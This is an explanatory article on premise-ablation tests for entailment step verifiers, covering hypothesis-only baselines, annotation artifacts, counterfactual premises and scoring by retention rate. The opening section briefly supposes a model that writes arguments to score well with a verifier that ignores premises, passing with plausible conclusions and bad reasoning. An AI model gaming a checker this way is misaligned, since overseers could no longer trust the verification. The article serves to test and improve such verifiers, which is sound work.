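# Testing whether entailment step verifiers read the premises: deletion, swapping and counterfactual premises

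## What does a step verifier check, and what would it mean to ignore the premises?

An entailment step verifier is a model that scores whether one step of a written argument follows from its premises. Developers use these models to check the proofs and explanations that other models write, one inference at a time. A verifier may give high scores to conclusions that sound true and low scores to conclusions that sound false, regardless of the premises, and an ordinary accuracy figure would not reveal this. A system that writes arguments to score well with such a verifier could then pass with plausible conclusions and bad reasoning. Researchers test for this fault with premise ablation, in which they change or remove the premises, keep the conclusion the same, and see whether the score changes.

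### Steps and entailment

A step is one inference from a set of premises to a single conclusion. For example, the premises "Copper is a metal" and "Metals conduct electricity" entail the conclusion "Copper conducts electricity".

Entailment is the relation that holds when anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, use the definition from formal logic. A set of premises S entails a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, when every interpretation that makes all of S true also makes C true. A computer can check this by adding the negation of C to S and asking whether all the sentences can be true together. If they can't, S entails C. In the copper step, the test is whether copper could be a metal, all metals could conduct electricity, and copper could still fail to conduct. It could not, so the step is valid. (The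 logic has one odd corner. Premises that contradict each other entail everything, so Ansari and Liza check separately that the premises are consistent.)

Most written arguments are looser than this, and so is the standard that most verifiers learn. *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), NIST's guidelines for a contest between entailment systems, counts a text as entailing a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge, but a judge may not confirm the hypothesis from that knowledge alone, regardless of the text, so a verifier that ignores the premises breaks the guidelines.

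The correct verdict therefore depends on both the premises and the conclusion, and changing the premises can reverse it. Ansari and Liza tested steps from P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems with human-written proofs in which the writer cites the premises behind each step. They had a language model translate the conclusions into logic and a solver check each one against the cited premises only. On this check, 230 steps failed. When they checked the same conclusions against all the premises of the problem, 191 passed. A verifier whose verdict depended only on the conclusion would have been wrong once on each of those 191. The translations were not always faithful, though. In a sample of 50 steps that passed, Ansari and Liza judged 46 of the translations faithful.

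### From three labels to one score

A step verifier takes the premises and conclusion of a step and returns a step score, here a number between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold, often 0.5, and accepts the step if the score reaches it.

Many verifiers grew out of natural-language inference, the task of sorting pairs of texts under three labels. Given the two copper premises, the labels work like this:

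| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity. | Entailment: it follows from the premises. |
| Copper is reddish. | Neutral: the premises leave it open. |
| Copper does not conduct electricity. | Contradiction: the premises rule it out. |

The neutral label is the one to watch. Copper really is reddish, and a careful classifier should still refuse to call the sentence entailed.

A classifier gives each of three labels a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If it gives 0.90 to entailment, 0.08 to neutral and 0.02 to contradiction, the simplest step score is the entailment probability, 0.90. The other two labels count as a single "no", since a step fails whether its premises contradict the conclusion or leave it open. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) merge the labels this way in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* when they turn inference datasets into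 tests for verifiers.

They also describe how to get a score from a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains the premise and the hypothesis, followed by the question "Given the premise, is the hypothesis correct?" The score is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), where p is the probability the model assigns to that word as its answer. If p(Yes) is 0.6 and p(No) is 0.2, the score is 0.75. They could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they used its "Yes" or "No" answer instead.

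Because of how that prompt is worded, a model that answered only "is the hypothesis correct?" would still give sensible answers, including the right one on the copper step.

### Where step verifiers are used

One use is in entailment trees. A tree starts from known facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions, and uses those as premises for further steps until it reaches the final claim. For example, "Copper conducts electricity" and "This wire is copper" combine to give "This wire conducts electricity". *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first dataset of such trees, built from school science questions and their correct answers. It has 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps in total. Its annotators used the looser standard, under which a step counts if a person would typically make the inference.

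*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) uses a verifier to guide the building of trees like these. One model proposes steps, and a second, trained separately to tell valid steps from invalid ones, scores them. Given facts score 1.0, and each later node takes the minimum of its own step score and the scores of its premises. A tree whose steps score 0.95 and 0.6 scores 0.6 overall. The search looks for the tree with the highest overall score, so a verifier error can change which argument the system presents.

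The other main use is checking chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Sanyal and colleagues used their verifier to discard chains that did not support their answers, then took a vote among the rest. Accuracy rose by 6% on average over three multiple-choice datasets. This doesn't show that the verifier followed the reasoning, because a filter that favoured plausible answers could also raise accuracy.

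Some newer checkers use a solver for the logical part. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into first-order logic and tests whether the context and earlier steps entail it. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks steps while the model is still writing, and lets each step use only the original premises and conclusions that have already passed. The solver's only information about copper is in the formulas it receives, but the component that translates the English into formulas may have much more.

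### Valid, true and grounded

A different step goes from the premises "Whales are fish" and "All fish have gills" to the conclusion "Whales have gills". The first premise and the conclusion are false, but the step is valid because anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion. A correct verifier should give it a high score.

A separate check should catch the false premise. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) answers questions by building a proof tree, and it checks premises and steps separately. For each step, its model scores whether each premise is true and whether the premises together entail the conclusion, with a threshold of 0.5 for each score. The score of a one-step proof is the product of these scores. With made-up numbers, the whale argument might get 0.02 for "Whales are fish", 0.97 for "All fish have gills" and 0.98 for the step, so the product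 is about 0.02. The system rejects the argument, and the separate scores show that the first premise is the problem. If the step score were also 0.02, the system would still reject the argument, but the scores would wrongly indicate that the step was faulty too.

Tafjord and colleagues give an example that an early version of their model wrote: a rabbit is an animal, animals have six legs, so a rabbit has six legs. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false.

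People easily mistake a third property, groundedness, for truth. A premise is grounded if it comes from the source text or from an earlier conclusion. Suppose a passage mentions only that copper is a metal, and a model adds "Metals conduct electricity" from memory. The added premise is true and the step is valid, but the step is not grounded. If a story states that whales are fish and that all fish have gills, the whale step is valid and grounded, but its conclusion is false in the real world.

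Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, label more than 5,000 steps separately for validity and groundedness. They call a step "sound" if it is both. Logic textbooks use the same word for a valid argument with true premises, but a "sound" step in this dataset can have a false conclusion.

### What ignoring the premises looks like

Conclusion plausibility is how likely a conclusion seems to someone who reads it alone, without its premises. It can vary independently of validity, which gives four kinds of step:

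| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | Copper is a metal. Metals conduct electricity. So copper conducts electricity. | Whales are fish. All fish have gills. So whales have gills. |
| Invalid step | Copper is a metal. Some metals are magnetic. So copper conducts electricity. | Whales live in the sea. All fish have gills. So whales have gills. |

Every premise in the bottom row is true, so checking facts will not expose the invalid steps. They are invalid because their conclusions don't follow from their premises.

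A verifier that scores only a conclusion's plausibility would accept both copper steps and reject both whale steps. It would be right about the valid copper step and the invalid whale step, and wrong about the other two. It would need no understanding of inference to do this, and it would give a conclusion the same score whatever the premises were.

The accuracy of the plausibility-only verifier depends entirely on the test set. It equals the share of steps that are either valid with a plausible conclusion or invalid with an implausible one. If a set of 1,000 steps has 450 of each of these kinds and 50 of each of the other two, the verifier scores 90%. If the set has 250 of each of the four kinds, it scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

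Real models fall somewhere between this caricature and a perfect judge. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten language models to judge syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about categories such as dogs and canines. They counted a conclusion as plausible if it was true in the real world. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered without writing out any reasoning, next to what a plausibility-only verifier would get:

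| Kind of step | Qwen2.5-32B | Plausibility-only verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 100% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98% | 100% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 61% | 0% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 68% | 0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise the gap in a single number, the content effect. Among valid steps, they subtract the accuracy on implausible conclusions from the accuracy on plausible ones. Among invalid steps, they reverse the subtraction, and then they average the two differences. The score is 1 for a model that judges only by plausibility and 0 for one that plausibility does not influence. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35, which fell to 0.10 when it wrote out its reasoning first. So the model was clearly using the premises, but plausibility still influenced its verdicts. Psychologists have known for decades that people also tend to call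 an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

The hiding effect appears in these numbers too. The model's accuracy averages 82% over the four kinds of step, but it would be about 96% on a test set with the 450/450/50/50 mix.

The same failure can occur in a verifier that relies mostly on symbolic logic. In Sadeddine and Suchanek's hybrid verifier, VANESSA, a symbolic solver does the deduction and a language model judges whether one short sentence entails another. VANESSA accepted this step: all professional tennis players are athletes, Djokovic is an athlete, so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The language model had judged that being an athlete entails being a tennis player. Sadeddine and Suchanek suspect that it had learned that Djokovic plays tennis professionally. This is a single case and the explanation is a guess, but the step belongs in the bottom-left cell of the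 four-way table.

Some test designers now balance the four kinds. SemEval, a series of shared tests for language-processing systems, ran a 2026 contest on judging whether syllogisms are valid regardless of their content, and ranked entrants by the ratio of accuracy to content effect. The data has 960 syllogisms spread evenly over the four kinds, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the competing systems. One sample item argues that every canine is a mammal because some canines are not fish and no fish are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises.

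The datasets behind step verifiers weren't designed to test whether verifiers read the premises. EntailmentBank has only valid steps, and they lead to correct answers to science questions, so nearly all of them resemble the valid copper step, with a plausible conclusion that follows from its premises. Sadeddine and Suchanek point out that a dataset like this can't test a verifier until someone adds invalid steps. How those steps are made affects whether their conclusions are plausible. Negating the conclusion gives "Copper does not conduct electricity", which a plausibility-only verifier correctly rejects without looking at the premises. Deleting the premise "Metals conduct electricity" leaves a plausible conclusion with too little support, and the same verifier wrongly accepts the step.

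Tafjord and colleagues got their bad steps by having a model argue for wrong answers to EntailmentBank's questions. Every conclusion reached that way is false, while EntailmentBank's own conclusions are true. The label would match the truth of the conclusion exactly if there were no steps like the rabbit one, where the inference is valid but the conclusion is false. The more closely the two match, the better a model could guess the label from the conclusion alone.

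## Does a strong conclusion-only baseline show that a verifier ignores its premises?

A conclusion-only baseline is a model trained and tested on conclusions without their premises. The literature calls it a hypothesis-only baseline because researchers in natural-language inference call the conclusion the hypothesis. It measures how many of a dataset's labels a model can predict without the premises. A strong baseline shows that the conclusions alone are enough to predict many of the labels. A verifier trained on the same dataset is a different model that had the premises during training and may still use them, so only a test of the verifier can show whether it ignores them.

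### How a conclusion gives away its label

The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 examples. For each photo caption, crowdworkers wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers relied on a few habits. For entailment, they made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral, they added a detail or purpose that the caption didn't mention. For contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged this. The sample caption described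 two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with the entailment label.

Language models seem to produce similar patterns when they, rather than crowdworkers, write the sentences. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a conclusion-only classifier trained on SNLI got 72% of SNLI's labels right, and 88% of the labels in a similar dataset that GPT-4 wrote.

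In proof collections such as EntailmentBank, the cue is whether the conclusion is true. This can closely match the label once developers add invalid steps that argue for wrong answers. No particular word predicts the label there, so a list of suspicious words would not reveal the problem.

### What Poliak and colleagues found

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) measured how well a classifier could predict labels from conclusions alone on ten datasets. They used InferSent, a standard classifier of the time that turns the premise and the conclusion into vectors and predicts a label from the pair. They removed the premise half, trained the rest on conclusions only, and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

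| Dataset | Source of the conclusions | Conclusion-only model | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowdworkers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates, from another task's data | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Generated automatically | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |
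| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rule-based rewriting | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced with names or nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The conclusion-only model scored higher than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SNLI it scored twice as high, and on SPR it beat the best reported result with the premises. On the other four datasets, it gave every example the most common label.

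The cues varied, and one in FN+ was grammar. The automatic paraphrasing often produced ungrammatical sentences, and these were mostly labelled as not entailed. Of 50 conclusions that the model correctly marked as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly marked as not entailed.

SPR asks about the properties of things in a sentence, such as whether they are sentient. The model correctly guessed that "Experts were sentient" was true and that "The campaign was sentient" was false. Poliak and colleagues distinguished this knowledge about the world from writing habits, and thought relying on it was "not strictly wrong" for a system meant to understand language. It would be wrong for a step verifier, though, because someone who asks whether a step is valid already suspects that the conclusion is plausible and wants to know whether the premises support it.

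### How much the premises add

Accuracy is a crude way to measure how much of the label a conclusion gives away. Information theory has a more exact one. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label Y once someone knows the conclusion C. H(Y|C,P) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the premises P as well. What the premises add is the difference:

H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,P)

In the previous section's set of 1,000 steps, 450 were valid with a plausible conclusion, 450 were invalid with an implausible one, and 50 were of each remaining kind. If plausibility is the only clue in a conclusion, it predicts whether a step is valid with 90% accuracy, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the premises then settle the question, they add 0.47 bits. In a set with 250 steps of each kind, plausibility doesn't help, and the premises add a full bit.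 If every plausible conclusion came from a valid step and every implausible one from an invalid step, the premises would add nothing, and a model could get a perfect score in training without using them.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for English text, because they assume a perfect predictor. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces it with the best predictor in a chosen family of models and calls the resulting quantity usable information. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which contains information about the enemy's plans that a reader without the key cannot use. *Conditional probing* (2021) defines the version needed here, the usable information in one input beyond what another input already supplies.

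Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the idea to SNLI. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on several versions of the input, and measured how much probability each resulting model gave to the correct labels of new examples. These are the results in bits:

| Input to BERT | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
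|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and conclusion | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Conclusion only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

With three equally common labels, the uncertainty about the label is 1.58 bits. BERT extracted about 1.19 bits of information about the label on average from the whole input and 0.57 from the conclusion alone, so the premises added about 0.62. The premises alone don't help predict the label because SNLI pairs the same caption with all three labels.

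*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad et al., 2024) turns comparisons of this sort into pass-or-fail tests for datasets. One test checks whether a single feature holds all the usable information, and a dataset passes if the rest of the input adds more than 0.01 bits. With the conclusion as the feature, SNLI would pass easily, even though a model can guess more than two-thirds of its labels from the conclusion alone. The size of the premises' contribution is therefore more informative than whether the dataset passes.

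The 0.62 bits show that the full-input BERT model did better than the version without premises, so it must have used the premises on at least some examples. But an average can't show what the model does when the conclusion points to one label and the premises to another.

### The case that models take the shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that classifiers trained on premises and conclusions together "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis". They divided SNLI's test set into an Easy part, which their conclusion-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. Then they tested three strong classifiers that had trained on both premises and conclusions. The best one scored 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part, and the other two showed similar gaps. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2020 survey, makes the same inference more cautiously, saying that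 an above-chance baseline suggests that models learn to exploit the cue the baseline uses.

The Hard score is evidence against a strong version of this claim. The Hard part contains only examples that the conclusion-only classifier got wrong, so a model that relied on the same cues in the same way would score zero on it. The full-input model scored 72.7%, so it was doing something else most of the time. The 20-point gap between the Easy and Hard scores may still come from partial reliance on the cue. The Hard examples may also be harder for ordinary reasons, since Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that the Easy ones include genuine inferences such as "a dog is an animal".

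A model can learn to rely entirely on the conclusion. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy dataset in which the premise entails the conclusion exactly when both begin with the same letter. In the training set, every entailed conclusion also had the letter "c" added to the end. A classifier that received both parts learned to look for the "c". On a test set without it, the classifier answered "false" every time and did no better than chance. The paper also proposes training methods that discourage this. In this training set, the premises add no information about the label beyond what the conclusion gives, because the "c" determines every label. SNLI is a less extreme case, so the toy result doesn't carry over directly.

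### The reply from Srikanth and Rudinger

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that a baseline forces a model to use the cue by removing everything else. They compare it to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the relevant information is hidden, but may still learn the task properly if all the information is available.

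Their first experiment fine-tuned pairs of RoBERTa models, which are close relatives of BERT, with one model in each pair given the whole input and the other only part of it. On SNLI, the conclusion-only model scored 70% and the full-input model 91%. On a dataset where the task is to judge whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely, the model given only the new sentence scored 65% and the full-input model 82%. The full-input models were also usually more confident in the correct label. This is the same kind of evidence as the 0.62 bits and has the same limit.

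The second experiment tests the model on examples where the cue and the premises point to different labels. Srikanth and Rudinger picked test examples that either the conclusion-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain a cue. One author rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the conclusion alone. For example, one conclusion described a girl riding an ox in a desert. In the original premise she walked the ox through a green field, which contradicts the conclusion, and in the new premise the ox carried her across the Sahara, which entails it. The other author then labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on the SNLI examples, where 1 is perfect agreement).

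They made 300 such examples from SNLI, 50 for each possible change of label. A model that judged only by the conclusion would keep its old answer and get almost all of them wrong. These are the accuracies of the full-input RoBERTa model, which had no further training:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
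| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. On another 300 examples from the second task, the model scored about 75%. A word-counting model that received the full input scored 16% and 24%, so the new premises did not simply contain new giveaway words.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to use premises from a dataset full of cues, but it doesn't show that the cues have no effect. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% when a neutral example became an entailment. The model often kept answering "neutral" although the new premise supported the conclusion. It had no general trouble with entailment, since it got 90% of the contradictions that became entailments right. It may have been responding to the extra details that workers put in neutral sentences, but that is a guess. Each cell has only 50 examples,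 and the accuracies are the best of five training runs.

The entailment row matters most for a step verifier, because there the edit breaks a valid step. The model was wrong on 24% of these. A verifier would accept at most about a quarter of the broken steps, since some of the errors may be confusions between neutral and contradiction, which it treats alike. The paper's title is therefore too strong, although the paper concludes more carefully that a baseline is enough to show that models *might* be ignoring the premises, but not that they are. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later automated this kind of check as the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, and found that whether models ignore part of the input depends on the dataset.

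### One cue, two kinds of judge

The clearest evidence that a cue can be present in the data without a model using it comes from a related task. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied language models that read the log of an AI agent's run and pick the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's designers had inserted the error artificially, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. A rule that always picks the last step with any written reasoning, whatever its content, is right 99.7% of the time.

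Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, which moved the cue to the end of the log and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1, which was only prompted, scored 58.8% before the change and lost 4.2 points. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0 points. Four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored between 99.7% and 100%, and lost between 31 and 99 points. The extra text made the task somewhat harder for all the judges, since a classifier that could not see the cue also lost 9 points, but this explains only a small part of the largest losses. Qwen3-8B, one of the two fine-tuned models, lost only 4.5 points on the same change before its fine-tuning.

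The cue was equally available to every judge, but only those trained on the labels depended on it, and the baseline could not have shown this. The fine-tuned judges looked better than GPT-4.1 until Xu and Gao moved the cue.

### A weak baseline doesn't clear the verifier either

Dataset builders also use low conclusion-only scores as evidence that models need the premises. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that language models given only the conclusions got F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. It takes this as a sign that models have to reason over both the premises and the conclusions. But a sensible model would also get a low F1 score if it mostly answered "neutral" when it had no premises. With three equally common labels, answering "neutral" every time gives an average F1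 of about 17%.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains why a failed conclusion-only baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts that use the premise. The paper describes a version of SNLI in which every premise was replaced by the name of the correct label. Each conclusion appeared once with each label, so a conclusion-only model could do no better than chance, while a full-input model could get everything right by reading off the answer. Real data has milder versions of this. On ordinary SNLI, the paper's conclusion-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. A word like "camera" tells a human reader almost nothing about whether a boy is crying, but the pairing was common enough in training for the model to learn it. Such a model does respond to its premises, since changing the noun can change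 its answer, but it isn't checking whether they support the conclusion.

A verifier can also rely on a shortcut that doesn't come from the dataset. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) contains 3,000 steps designed to mix true and false statements with valid and invalid reasoning. A rule that accepted a step exactly when all its statements were true would be right on 62% of them, barely better than the 60% from accepting everything, so the truth of the statements is a poor guide to the label. GPT-4 nevertheless rejected 90% of the invalid steps that contained a false statement and only 42% of the invalid steps in which every statement was true. An example of the second kind is "armor is made of metal, metal conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity."

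Some of that difference may come from the steps themselves, since true premises about the right subject can come close to supporting a conclusion, and crowdworkers' labels for such steps are noisy. But GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt, so it can't have learned to judge conclusions by plausibility from BaRDa's labels. A model with extensive world knowledge can do this whatever its test data looks like, and no baseline trained on that data would reveal it. The test has to change the premises given to the verifier and record the effect on its score.

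## How is a premise-ablation test built and scored?

To build a premise-ablation test, the tester collects steps that the verifier accepts and changes their premises so that the conclusion no longer follows, keeping the conclusion word for word. The verifier then scores each changed step, and the tester compares the new score with the original. Let s(P, C) be the score of a step with premises P and conclusion C, P′ the changed premises, and τ the acceptance threshold, which is 0.5 in the examples below. If the verifier depends on the premises, s(P′, C) should fall below τ.

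### Collecting the steps

The test starts from steps the verifier accepts because changing the premises should make it reject them, and a step it already rejects can't show that change. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* applies the same rule to classifiers with three labels. A mismatched premise usually makes "neutral" the right answer, so the test leaves out every example that the classifier labelled neutral with its original premise. The test therefore can't show whether the model uses the premises on those examples.

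The cleanest test set contains only steps that the verifier accepts and that a solver or a human judge has also found valid. A verifier might wrongly accept "Copper is a metal. Some metals are magnetic. So copper conducts electricity." Deleting a premise can't break this entailment, because it never held. The tester can report such wrongly accepted steps separately, as ordinary errors.

To delete a single premise, the tester also has to know that the conclusion needs it. For steps written in formal logic, the tester can check this by removing the premise and running a solver on the remaining ones. If they no longer entail the conclusion, the removed premise was necessary. In one proof that Ansari and Liza checked, a step about a monitor called LG34 needs both of its premises, that LG34 is a lab monitor and that every lab monitor is discounted.

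Steps in ordinary English often contain a redundant premise. If the copper step also listed "Copper is one of the best electrical conductors", the tester could delete "Metals conduct electricity" and the step would still be valid. A good verifier would keep its score high, and a tester who overlooked the redundancy would count that as a failure.

### Changing the premises

The original step is "Copper is a metal. Metals conduct electricity. So copper conducts electricity." The conclusion is the same in every row of the table.

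| Change | Premises that the verifier now receives | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all the premises | (none) | Reject |
| Delete one necessary premise | Copper is a metal. | Reject |
| Swap in another step's premises | Whales live in the sea. All fish have gills. | Reject |
| Swap the predicate and keep the entities | Copper is a metal. Metals cannot store electricity. | Reject |
| Insert a counterfactual premise | Copper is a metal. No metal conducts electricity. | Reject |
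| Put an invented word in one premise | Copper is a drimmel. Metals conduct electricity. | Reject |
| Put the same invented word in both premises | Copper is a drimmel. Drimmels conduct electricity. | Accept |
| Shuffle the order | Metals conduct electricity. Copper is a metal. | Accept |

A verifier that scored only the conclusion's plausibility would accept all eight versions. Some of the changes are easier than others for a verifier to pass without checking the inference.

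Deleting all the premises is the simplest change but the hardest to interpret. A verifier trained on pairs of texts may never have received an empty premise, so its score could reflect the unusual input rather than a tendency to judge conclusions alone. One way to avoid this is to replace the premises with an irrelevant true sentence. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the premise in all 279 pairs of a set of mathematical sentences with "Right adjoints preserve limits", a theorem of category theory. Four language models then labelled essentially all the conclusions neutral, the correct label.

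Deleting one necessary premise keeps the input natural and leaves most of the relevant vocabulary in place. This makes the test harder but the expected verdict less certain, because a reader can often supply the missing premise from general knowledge.

A premise swap always gives the verifier a full set of premises. The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test draws each new premise at random from another example in the same dataset, five times per example to reduce the influence of any single draw. A random premise might still leave the old label correct, so the test's designers checked 50 swapped pairs by hand for each dataset. The old label was wrong for all 50 pairs in each of the three inference datasets they used. They dropped SNLI after a similar check because too many swapped pairs were still related.

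Swapped premises are often about a different subject. A verifier could reject the whale premises because they share no words with a conclusion about copper, and the test's designers acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap could get a near-perfect score. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, avoid this by changing only the predicate, the part of the sentence that relates the entities. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They changed the premise to "George Bush resided in Texas", which mentions the same man and state but doesn't support the conclusion.

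To keep the new sentences natural, McKenna and colleagues sorted entities into 48 types, such as person or location, and used only predicates that fit the types in the original. They checked the new pairs by hand and found that 86.6% were not entailments, 3.8% were undecided and 9.6% were still entailments by accident. A perfect verifier would accept that last group, so accepting about 10% of the pairs on this test would not indicate a fault.

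A counterfactual premise makes the opposite conclusion follow. It has to replace the premise it contradicts. If the tester only adds "No metal conducts electricity" to the two original premises, the premises contradict each other, so they still formally entail the conclusion, although most readers would reject the step. People usually write counterfactual premises by hand, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, so these sets tend to be small.

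An invented word removes any help from world knowledge, since no model has learned whether drimmels conduct electricity. If the tester replaces "metal" with "drimmel" in only one premise, the link between copper and metals breaks, and the verifier should reject the step. If the tester replaces it in both premises, the link holds under the new name, and the verifier should still accept the step. The two versions contain almost the same words, so a verifier that judges both correctly is probably following the link.

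### Changes that should make no difference

A verifier's score may fall after a deletion only because its scores fall after any edit. The order shuffle tests for this, because the order of the premises doesn't affect whether they entail the conclusion. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several more controls of this kind, which repeat a premise, add an irrelevant one, or rename a predicate throughout the premises and the conclusion. Renaming turns the copper step into "Copper is a drimmel. Drimmels florp electricity. So copper florps electricity." Because renaming also changes the conclusion, it checks the verifier's reasoning in general and is not a premise ablation.

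Even a small change of wording can alter the logic. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the premise "My car has four wheels" and the conclusion "I own a car." Replacing "car" with "vehicle" in the premise breaks the entailment, because someone with a four-wheeled vehicle may not have a car. To avoid such errors, they edit a logical formula using rules that preserve its meaning, then have a language model translate it back into English. They still had to check samples of the translations.

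The opposite problem is a verifier that accepts everything. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested language models on worked solutions to maths problems, some intact and some missing a necessary step. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered "VALID" on 148 of 150 items. Such a model would accept nearly every ablated step, but this wouldn't show that it judged by plausibility. Madiraju recommends including plainly invalid solutions, such as ones with arithmetic errors. A verifier that accepts those too has a general bias towards yes.

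### Turning scores into rates

The most direct measure is the score drop:

score drop = s(P, C) − s(P′, C)

If the copper step scores 0.92 with both premises and 0.31 with one, the drop is 0.61. If it scores 0.92 with both and 0.88 with one, the drop is 0.04, and removing the premise made almost no difference.

Some language models give a verdict rather than a score. McKenna and colleagues asked their models to choose between A (entailment), B (neutral) and C (contradiction), and converted the choice into a score using t, the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. The score is 0.5 + 0.5t for A and 0.5 − 0.5t for B or C. For example, an A with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.9, and a B with the same probability scores 0.1.

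Different patterns can produce the same average drop. A drop of 0.45 could mean that every score fell by 0.45, or that half fell by 0.90 and the rest didn't move. Srikanth and Rudinger found a mild case of the second pattern when testing a model on whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. When they edited the context so that the right answer changed, the model's confidence in the old answer usually fell, but it stayed high in a small cluster of examples.

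The retention rate counts verdicts instead:

retention rate = (steps accepted both before and after the change) / (steps accepted before the change)

attentiveness = 1 − retention rate

The retention rate and the score drop apply only to changes that should break the entailment. For an order shuffle, a retention rate near 100% is the right result. The retention rate also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that goes from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a changed verdict, while one that goes from 0.99 to 0.55 counts as retained. Reporting the drop alongside the rate is therefore useful, because it shows how far the scores moved.

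When each step gets several random swaps, the tester calculates the rate for each round of swaps and takes the average. The spread between rounds shows how much the result depends on which premises the tester drew. The tester needs a separate margin of error to show how much the result would change with a different set of steps.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a tester takes 200 valid steps that a verifier accepts and deletes one necessary premise from each. The verifier still accepts 120 of the altered steps, so its retention rate is 120/200 = 60% and its attentiveness is 40%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 points, so the retention rate for similar steps probably lies between 53% and 67%.

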